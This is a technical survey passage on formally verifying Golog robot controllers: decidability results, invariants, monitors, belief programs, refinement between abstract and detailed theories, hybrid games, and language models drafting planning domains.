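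De Giacomo and colleagues state that verification itself can check whether a theory is bounded if the initial description is bounded, while Zarrieß and Claßen call the condition undecidable in general. These claims can both be right, because the test depends on whether a bound b is given. For a given b, the verifier can block everything that exceeds b and check whether the blocking ever makes a difference. If no b is given, it can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, but this search never ends for an unbounded theory.

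The track seems to be bounded, since its only fluent has one value at a time. But the theorem also assumes that the theory has no functions except constants and no predicates except fluents, and the track's axioms use addition and subtraction. The designer could replace these with an unchanging fluent Next(x, y), which is true when y comes directly after x. On an endless track, Next is true of infinitely many pairs, so the theory isn't bounded and the theorem doesn't apply. With a wall at position 6, only six pairs remain and the theorem applies. The corridor's axioms also use arithmetic, yet all its loops stopped, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for an answer but not necessary.

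The result extends to ConGolog programs. In *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues store the program separately from the objects it picks, as in the graph for the coffee delivery, and prove that verification over a bounded theory is then decidable. They exclude recursive procedures and the construct that starts any number of concurrent copies of a program, because both need unlimited memory even without any data.

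One of their formulas needs care. They express "the program terminates on every run" as

```
μZ. ( Final ∨ [−]Z )
```

where Final means that the program may stop and [−]Z means that Z holds after every possible step. If the program is stuck, with no possible step and no permission to stop, [−]Z is vacuously true and the formula counts the program as terminated. The designer has to add the condition that some step is possible.

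### Restrictions on effects

Other results rely on limiting what actions can change. Zarrieß and Claßen (2014), in *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of GOLOG Programs*, report that earlier work by Claßen, Liebenberg and Lakemeyer removed both obstacles to termination in the labelling method for program graphs. Restricting formulas to two variables makes the equivalence test decidable, and restricting actions to local effects ensures that the labels eventually stop changing, provided that the program never picks objects freely.

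An action has local effects if it can change a fluent only for objects among its parameters or named in the axiom. For example, removing a cup from a table has local effects, but moving a briefcase does not, because everything inside it moves too.

Zarrieß and Claßen's result requires that effects be local, that the program use only a fixed list of actions with their objects filled in, and that all formulas belong to C2. C2 is the part of first-order logic with two variables and the ability to count, as in "at most three cups are dirty". Any series of actions, however long, then amounts to a finite list of facts that it has made true or false, and there are only finitely many such lists.

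There may still be infinitely many starting states, so the method groups them into types. Two starting states have the same type if every relevant sentence has the same truth value in both, initially and after each possible list of changes. For example, suppose the program can remove an object b from a table. In the first starting state, only b is on the table. In the second, another object is there too. "Something is on the table" is true in both, but after the robot removes b, it is true only in the second, so the two states have different types.

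This gives a finite graph, and the whole check takes at most nondeterministic doubly exponential time. Dropping any one of the three conditions makes the problem undecidable again. For instance, a program that can pick objects freely can use fresh objects as the cells of a Turing machine's tape.

In 2016, Zarrieß and Claßen relaxed the condition on effects. In their example, a virtual machine moves from one server to another and takes all its processes with it, however many there are. Exogenous attacks can overload a server that hosts malware, and exogenous repairs restore it. The new condition concerns the formulas that describe which objects an action affects. These formulas define a graph of fluents, with an arrow from F to G if one of the formulas for F mentions G. A theory is acyclic if this graph has no cycles, and flat if the formulas contain no quantifiers, even if the graph has cycles.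 Verification is decidable for both classes, but the paper gives no bound on the running time. Both conditions are easy to check by reading the axioms, unlike boundedness.

The counter machine belongs to neither class. The new value of C0 depends on its old value, which is a cycle, and the formula contains ∃y. The endless track has the same form, with the robot's position in place of C0. The designer could make its effects local by naming the old and new positions in each action, as in move(3, 4), but the program would then need infinitely many different actions.

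These results are about what happens on some run or on every run, not what the robot can ensure. In the server example, one property is that if both servers are overloaded again and again on every run, then on some run all the processes on the virtual machine are available again and again. The attacks on that run may happen to come at convenient times.

### Guessing an invariant

A verifier doesn't always need the complete set of safe states. Any formula I that meets three conditions is enough to show that the robot can stay safe for ever:

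```
D0  ⊨  I[S0]
I   ⊃  ¬Bad
I   ⊃  Step(I)
```

The first condition ensures that the start is inside I, and the other two ensure that I is inside the greatest fixpoint. A controller can then keep I invariant by always choosing an action that keeps I true whatever event follows. Checking a guess for I takes one round of regression, however many rounds the full loop would need. For the corridor with strong pushes, the guess pos ≤ 1 passes in one round, while the loop needs five rounds to find it.

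A guess can also succeed where the loop never ends. Imagine a robot on an endless conveyor belt that carries it one place closer to an edge in every round, unless it is anchored. No action anchors or releases it. If d is its distance from the edge and d = 0 is bad, the approximants are

```
Xi  ≡  ( Anchored ∧ d > 0 )  ∨  d > i
```

and each round excludes one more distance for a robot that isn't anchored. An anchored robot remains in every approximant, but this proves nothing while the loop is running. The guess "Anchored ∧ d > 0" proves in one round that it is safe.

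A similar guess can show that the robot cannot guarantee a goal. The verifier needs a formula T that is true at the start, excludes the goal, and implies ¬Step(¬T), which means that whatever the robot does, the environment can keep T true. For docking with weak pushes, pos ≥ 2 is such a formula. Proving that the robot can reach a goal requires a quantity that must keep falling, like the pair of numbers for the track, because a set of states isn't enough.

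If a guess fails, it may be only slightly too weak. The safety loop repairs it by adding exactly the missing condition each round, but the rounds may never end. Heuristic strengthening instead adds a simpler condition that implies the missing one. This can skip infinitely many rounds, but it may also exclude the robot's starting state, and then the proof fails even if the property is true.

In *Automatic Verification of Golog Programs via Predicate Abstraction*, Mo, Li and Liu apply strengthening to programs that are supposed to finish. They prove partial correctness, which means that the result is right if the program finishes. For each loop, their system searches for a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start of every pass. An earlier system by Li and Liu used hand-made rules to strengthen candidate invariants and could not handle arithmetic.

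Predicate abstraction replaces those rules with a search. The system collects the predicates and terms that appear in the program and its specification, combines them into short formulas, and tries the shortest first. It also runs the program on one or two small user-provided examples and discards every candidate that is false at the start of some pass. An SMT solver, a prover with built-in arithmetic, checks the remaining candidates. If the solver takes too long, the system treats the answer as no.

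For example, a program visits all the cells of a row from right to left, and xpos is the number of cells left to visit. The requirement is that every cell from 1 to len has been visited at the end. The system finds the invariant "every cell x with xpos < x ≤ len has been visited", which is the same as the requirement when xpos reaches 0.

The printed axiom for xpos in this example is wrong. It allows the old value to remain after a move, so xpos would have two values and the theory would be contradictory. The working system probably used a correct version, because with the printed one the first candidate would have passed and the system would not have needed to find the invariant.

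Mo and colleagues tested six programs with arithmetic:

| Task | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Visit every cell of a row | 1.0 |
| Raise a number to 2N in steps of two | 1.0 |
| Multiply two numbers by repeated addition | 2.0 |
| Sort an array | 230 |
| Mark the non-zero entries of an array | 444 |
| Visit every cell of a square grid | not verified |

The last program failed because it needs two new conditions at once, and the system adds only one at a time. Searching for pairs would greatly increase the number of candidates.

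The more general search is also much slower on problems without arithmetic. Li and Liu's rules took at most 46 seconds for any property in the comparison, while the new system took up to 2,138 seconds, although the two ran on different computers.

Mo and colleagues also verified strategies against an opponent, which is the case closest to verifying a controller that faces exogenous events. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last stone loses. The strategy is always to leave a number of stones that is one more than a multiple of four. In the program, one player follows this strategy and the opponent may choose any move.

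Partial correctness alone is not enough here. If a faulty strategy takes two stones instead of three when four remain, and the opponent then takes one, a single stone is left and the strategy has no rule for that case. The program gets stuck and never finishes, so partial correctness holds vacuously for this run. The system therefore also checks that the strategy has a rule for every position it may face. For the correct strategy, the two checks took 13 and 3 seconds. For two versions of Chomp, a game in which players eat cookies from a grid and try to avoid a poisoned one, both checks together took less than ten seconds. In each case, a person supplied the strategy and the system only had to find the invariant.

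## What does a completed proof say about a real robot?

With pushes of strength up to 1, the safety loop proves that the corridor robot can stay off the stairs for ever from position 3. Formally, the result is D ⊨ Ψ[S0], where D is the action theory and Ψ is the statement "the robot can stay at position 5 or below for ever". Ψ is therefore true at the start in every model of D, meaning every complete arrangement of objects, positions and histories that makes all the axioms true. The proof thus covers every starting state that the initial description allows, and every series of events that the axioms and the one-push-per-action convention allow.

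The proof shows only that the robot can stay off the stairs in an actual corridor if the axioms are true there. The logic cannot establish that they are. If a push has strength 2, or a wheel slips when the robot tries to go back, an axiom is false and the proof no longer applies, although the robot may still avoid the stairs by luck.

Errors in the axioms are more dangerous when they enlarge the set of states that can be proved safe. Step requires one robot action that works against every event, so an extra event in the theory can only shrink this set. A missing event can enlarge it, as can a robot action in the theory that the real robot can't perform. A designer should therefore include doubtful events and leave out doubtful robot actions. Proofs that assume fairness are an exception because they rely on some event to bring the goal closer, and that event may be a doubtful one.

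### A gate that somebody opens

Take again the corridor with a gate at the top of the stairs, which stops the robot at position 5 while it is closed. No action in the theory opens or closes the gate, so its successor state axiom is

```
Closed(do(a, s))  ≡  Closed(s)
```

With pushes of strength up to 2, positions 2 to 5 are safe only while the gate is closed. Suppose the robot is at position 4 with the gate closed, and then a cleaner whom the theory does not represent opens the gate. The theory still entails that the gate is closed in every later situation. The next push can take the robot down the stairs, even though the verifier had correctly computed that position 4 was safe.

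Adding the sensor's reading, "the gate is open", to the theory makes the theory contradictory, because the axioms entail that the gate is not open. A contradictory theory entails every statement, including that the robot is safe.

The obvious repair is to add an event openGate. From position 3 the robot can go back to 2, but if somebody opens the gate then, that state is not safe. Position 3 is therefore no longer in the safe set, and neither are 4 and 5. Position 2 also leaves the set, because even after the robot steps back from it, a push can take the robot to 3. Only positions 0 and 1 remain, as if there were no gate. A designer who wants the larger safe set has to change the corridor instead of the theory, for instance by locking the gate.

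No designer can list everything that might happen. Adding an event that could change any fluent in any way would cover the omissions, but it would also make every position unsafe.

### What a monitor can detect and repair

*Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) defines monitoring as sensing with the intention to respond, outside the robot's individual skills. It lists halting the current action, replanning, and triggering a corrective action as possible responses. A monitor can also check the assumptions that a controller depends on. *Programming Robot Behaviors with Execution Management Functions* (2021) gives the example of checking that the lighting is good enough for visual recognition. For a verified controller, the assumptions to check are the axioms.

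In the corridor with pushes of strength up to 1, the monitor can compare each new position with the ones the theory allows. If the robot goes back from 3 to 2 and the sensor then reads 5, something has pushed it three places and the theory is false. But whether a position is safe does not depend on how the robot got there. Position 5 is in the safe set, so if the axioms hold from then on, the guarantee starts again from there. If the robot had gone back from 4 to 3, the same push would have taken it to 6, and the monitor would have detected the error only after the robot fell.

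A monitor can therefore restore the guarantee only if the departure from the model leaves the robot in a safe state. The controller can keep a margin for this by always going back when the robot is at position 3 or below. This takes the robot to 2 or below, and an ordinary push returns it to 3 at most. If a single push of strength 3 comes instead, the robot ends up no further than 5. It may not regain its margin after that, because an ordinary push after every step can hold it at 5, where a second strong push would be fatal.

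Detection also takes time. *ConditionNET* (2025) describes a monitor that learns to recognise from images whether an action's preconditions or effects hold. In one test, a person pulled the robot while it was pouring and caused a spill. The monitor had no expected state for the middle of the motion, so it reported the problem only when the effect of pouring should have been visible, and the robot then started its recovery routine. In another test, a person pushed the robot and prevented it from picking up a cloth. The monitor correctly detected that the precondition still held, and the robot tried again. Recovery worked in these tests because the spill could be wiped up and the cloth could be grasped on a second attempt.

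Sometimes the sensors do not provide enough evidence for either answer. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that reports "unknown" in such cases. In the corridor, the robot has to treat "unknown" as a possible push. The survey also warns that the response to a detected problem can itself be wrong.

When a robot gets an unexpected reading, the method in *Narrative based Postdictive Reasoning for Cognitive Robotics* (2013) tries to explain it by inserting a limited number of exogenous actions into the history. The method assumes that the theory contains every action that can occur and that no two exogenous actions share an effect. If a draught is the only event in the theory that opens the gate, the robot will conclude that a draught opened it, even if the cleaner did.

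### Two doors, one of them locked

A robot can also fail when every axiom is true. Suppose it has to leave a room and has enough charge to try one door. Exactly one of the doors d1 and d2 is locked, and the robot does not know which. The condition under which some action gets it out is that d1 or d2 is unlocked, and the initial description entails this:

```
D0  ⊨  ¬Locked(d1) ∨ ¬Locked(d2)
D0  ⊭  ¬Locked(d1)
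D0  ⊭  ¬Locked(d2)
```

The verifier therefore reports that the robot can get out. Choosing d2 wins in the models where d1 is locked, and choosing d1 wins in the others, but no single choice wins in all models. As with the robot that did not know whether it was in the dock, a winning strategy exists but is not epistemically feasible.

For a single round, the remedy is to check each robot action separately and accept the result only if the initial description entails the condition for one of them. Longer plans need more than this, since the robot may learn something on the way. Write K(φ) for "the robot knows φ". The condition for leaving in one step is then

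```
K(¬Locked(d1))  ∨  K(¬Locked(d2))
```

which is false at the start. If the robot has a sensing action that reveals whether d1 is locked, one of the two parts becomes true after that action, and the strategy "look, then take the unlocked door" works in every model. The cost is an extra round. In a corridor with pushes, somebody may push the robot while it looks.

Real sensors and motors are noisy, and then the robot may never know anything for certain. Belief programs are Golog programs whose tests concern the robot's degree of belief. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*, give the example of a robot on a line that starts at 0 and looks for coffee at 2:

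```
while B(pos = 2) < 1 do
    east | sense
endWhile
```

B(pos = 2) is the probability the robot assigns to being at 2. The action east moves it one place with probability 0.8 and two places with probability 0.2, and the robot does not observe which. The sensor reports correctly whether the coffee is there. The question is whether the robot has at most a 0.1 probability of ever becoming certain that it has reached the coffee, even under the best policy for choosing between the two actions.

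A policy must choose the same action in any two states in which the robot has the same beliefs. This rule prevents the mistake with the doors, since a policy can't use the true position unless the robot has learned it. With two actions, the best policy is to move and then sense. It succeeds if the robot happens to move two places, which has probability 0.2, so the answer to the question is no. With four actions, the robot can move and sense again if the sensor finds no coffee after the first move, since it must then be at 1. This raises the total probability to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. More actions can't improve on this, because a robot that has passed the coffee can't go back.

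The theory also separates the robot's beliefs from the facts. In the example, the robot is certain that it starts at 0, but the initial description also allows starting positions to the west. If it really starts further west, its chance of success with two actions is zero.

This extra precision takes a lot of computation. Verifying belief programs is undecidable in general. The algorithm tries policies with increasing numbers of actions, starting from one, up to a set limit. It returns "false" for the property if some policy exceeds the threshold, and "unknown" otherwise. It can therefore refute an upper bound on a probability but never confirm one. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of their prototype on the coffee example. With four actions, the slower version took about five and a half minutes and the faster one half a second. With five, both ran out of memory, although this world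 has only one coordinate and two kinds of action.

### From abstract actions to motors

An action such as *back* is a single step in the theory, but on the robot it is a program that starts motors and reads sensors. Hofmann compares two robots that can both drive around and pick things up. One has an arm that reaches far across a table. The other has to drive right up to the object, and its camera can interfere with the light barrier of the machine it is serving. An action theory that describes only driving and picking up fits both robots equally well, so a proof from it cannot show whether either robot can carry out the actions.

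One reply is to write a second, more detailed theory and prove that the guarantee carries over. In *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance connect the two theories with a refinement mapping, which has three parts:

- Each abstract fluent corresponds to a formula about the concrete fluents.
- Each action of the agent corresponds to a ConGolog program of concrete actions.
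- Each abstract action together with the environment's reaction corresponds to a program that determines which concrete outcomes count as that reaction.

In the paper's example of a driver who may get a flat tyre, the abstract action is "drive to the next place and try to fix any flat". In the program for this action, the driver drives, checks the tyre, and if it is flat, fits a spare if the place has one. The abstract reactions are no flat, a flat that the driver fixes, and a flat that she can't fix.

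The refinement theorem requires that an abstract action can produce a certain result exactly when its program in the detailed theory can produce the corresponding result. It also requires that whenever some run of an action's program can finish, the agent has a strategy that makes the program finish whatever the environment does. Under these conditions, an agent that can force a goal φ in the abstract theory can also force the concrete version of φ in the detailed theory. A companion theorem gives the same guarantee for whole programs without concurrency.

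The condition about finishing is necessary because matching results ensure only that some run of the program finishes. Suppose the program for back turns the wheels until the robot reaches the next mark on the floor. If people can hold the robot in place, it may never reach the mark, but the abstract theory would still treat back as one completed action followed by a push. Banihashemi and colleagues also give a stricter condition, that every run of the program finishes, which allows an executor that makes no choices.

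The driver wants to get from location 11 to location 13. The short route goes through 12, which has no spare, so a flat there would strand her. A longer route goes through 21, 31 and 22, which all have spares. The printed strategy drives only to places with a spare. Since 13 has none, she would wait at 22 forever. The strategy therefore needs an exception for the destination. With that exception, she can force her arrival in both theories.

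The two theories match only when an abstract action has finished, so the theorem does not rule out a robot swinging out over the stairs while backing from position 5 to 4. A designer would also have to check the safety condition at every concrete step. The results assume that the agent can observe the whole state. An extended version of the framework lets a reaction stand for a set of exogenous actions, so several small shoves during one step back could together count as one abstract push.

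Hofmann's thesis treats noise similarly. It maps an abstract program without randomness to a detailed program with noisy actions and sensors, and defines when the two are equivalent. His example is a robot driving towards a wall.

However many layers the designer adds, the lowest one is still a theory, and the designer still has to test its axioms against the machine. The refinement theorem makes this easier, because "the wheel turns by ten degrees" is simpler to test than "the robot goes back one place".

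### Durations and continuous motion

The corridor theory leaves out durations and continuous motion. Hofmann's timed version of Golog adds durations by describing the hardware with timed automata, which are graphs of states with clocks. For example, a camera goes from "off" to "booting", and then to "on" only after a fixed time.

On many robots, a lower layer of software handles such details and reports to the high-level program only whether an action succeeded. Hofmann objects that this makes formal guarantees about the details impossible. To prove that a robot never lifts a heavy object for more than ten seconds, the designer has to include the arm and a clock in the model. His synthesis method can then enforce the limit, though it scales poorly.

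In a timed automaton, only the clocks change continuously. To model a robot that slides towards the stairs, we also need its position to change continuously. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) uses games between a controller and its environment in which some moves follow differential equations. The player who controls such a move decides how long it lasts.

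In their introductory example, the controller has to keep a quantity x above 0 in every round, however many rounds the environment wants. The controller has two options. It can add a number a to the speed v as many times as it likes, or it can subtract 1 from v and choose a new a. Then x changes at speed v for as long as the environment chooses. Working backwards gives a condition for each point:

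```
before the motion         x > 0  ∧  v ≥ 0
before subtracting 1      x > 0  ∧  v ≥ 1
before adding a           x > 0  ∧  ( v ≥ 0  ∨  a > 0 )
start of the round        x > 0  ∧  ( v ≥ 0  ∨  a > 0 )
```

The speed v must not be negative when the motion begins, because the environment could then let the motion continue until x reaches 0. So subtracting 1 is safe only when v is at least 1. If a is positive, adding it is safe even when v is negative, because enough repetitions bring v up to 0.

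Like the labels in the characteristic graph, these formulas each correspond to a point in the program. They form a control envelope, a set of safe choices from which the controller can pick any. For loops, the method proposes an invariant and checks it instead of computing approximants until they converge. The rewriting is automatic when there are no loops and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions. The equations for a robot that drives in a circle don't have polynomial solutions, so they need other techniques.

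The same reasoning applies to a continuous corridor. Suppose people push the robot at a speed of at most u, and it can drive back at speed r while they push. If r is at least u, the robot can stay off the stairs from any distance by driving back. If it checks its position only every T seconds, it may stand still between checks only when it is more than u × T from the stairs. This corresponds to the rule that the discrete robot may stay only at position 4 or below.

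Kabra and colleagues also derive monitors from their envelopes. A monitor lets a controller take any action the envelope allows, so it could be used with an untrusted or learned controller. The monitor's guarantee still depends on the equations. If x actually changes at a lower speed than v, the monitor may allow an action that lets x reach 0.

### Models drafted by language models

Writing axioms takes expertise, and researchers now use language models to draft them. Most of this work uses PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, which describes actions by their preconditions and effects. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could produce the kind of abstract theory the refinement theorem needs. They gave it a detailed planning domain, a problem in that domain,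 a short description and the purpose of the abstraction. For example, if the purpose was to ignore the different kinds of accommodation, the model should merge the actions for booking a hotel and an Airbnb.

They wrote 35 new examples, so that the model could not have seen them in training, and ran each one five times. A validator and a planner looked for errors, and human experts scored how well the model had made the required changes:

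| Task | Examples | Lowest and highest average score | Syntax errors found by the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a detail, such as the view from a room | 10 | 97–100% | 0 |
| Merge alternative actions, with one worked example in the prompt | 8 | 87–100% | 4 |
| Merge a sequence of actions | 11 | 48–100% | 7 |
| Merge alternative sequences | 6 | 44–70% | 49 |

GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at finding the right fluents to go with them. It often used "or" in preconditions, although the prompt forbade it. Its written explanations sometimes did not match the domains it produced.

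Even a perfect score would not have been enough for the refinement theorem, because Banihashemi and colleagues did not ask for a refinement mapping or formally check whether the abstract domains were sound. The later *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026) defines an approximate soundness, which an abstraction has to satisfy only for a finite set of problem instances. In the corridor, this would be like checking three lengths, with no guarantee that the others behave the same way.

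Newer models do well on some narrow tasks. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate the goals of video game testers, and each model was correct more than 92% of the time. The three researchers work for a planning company. A goal is only a small part of a theory, and results on whole domains depend heavily on the model. In the tests of *PDDLCoder* (2026), a Gemma model produced PDDL without syntax errors in 92.5% of cases, GLM 4.7 Flash in 37.7% and Llama 4 Scout in 6.6%.

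A draft that is valid but wrong is a greater danger to a proof than a syntax error, which is easy to find. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) notes that a solvable generated problem may still have a weaker goal than the task, lack a constraint, or give an action the wrong effects. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accepted a draft only if a planner could solve it, a validator approved the plan, and the language model that wrote the draft, prompted separately as a critic, found no mismatch with the description. Many accepted drafts still differed from the reference version, and the same was true in runs with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A difference from the reference is not always an error, since one task can have several correct formal versions, but the checks cannot show which differences are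 harmless.

The gap was widest in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). Of 135 game models written by language models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The benchmark is small and made by hand. One error it describes in generated models is a missing stakeholder. In a game against the environment, leaving out a participant also leaves out its moves, which can make an unsafe state look safe.

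Planning with an unchecked model can be worse than using no model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a planner that looked three steps ahead using a verified program scored 7.5, the same as when it used the real environment. A simple rule that used no model scored 5, and a planner that looked two steps ahead using a language model's predictions scored 0. Some of the language model planner's failures may have occurred because the software could not read the model's replies and treated them as "nothing changes".

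Language models are a safer source of strategies than of axioms, because an attempt to prove that a wrong strategy works will fail, while a proof from wrong axioms may succeed without showing anything about the robot. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) includes prompts for generating a control strategy with a language model, in the same kind of game that Kabra and colleagues study.

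### Golog on physical robots

Physical robots have run Golog controllers for decades. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* describes Legolog, which controls a LEGO Mindstorms robot, and IndiGolog, a version of Golog for robots that must sense and react while a program runs. However, the evaluations by Claßen and by Hofmann and Claßen measured how long a computer took to verify or construct a controller, and did not test the controller on a robot.

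No published trial appears to have put a verified Golog controller on a physical robot and counted its failures. A trial of the corridor example would have to record the strength and timing of every push as well as every fall. A fall after a push of strength 2 would show that the axioms were wrong about how hard people push. If the robot fell when no push was stronger than 1, that would suggest a fault in the sensors, the program that carries out "back", or the verifier.
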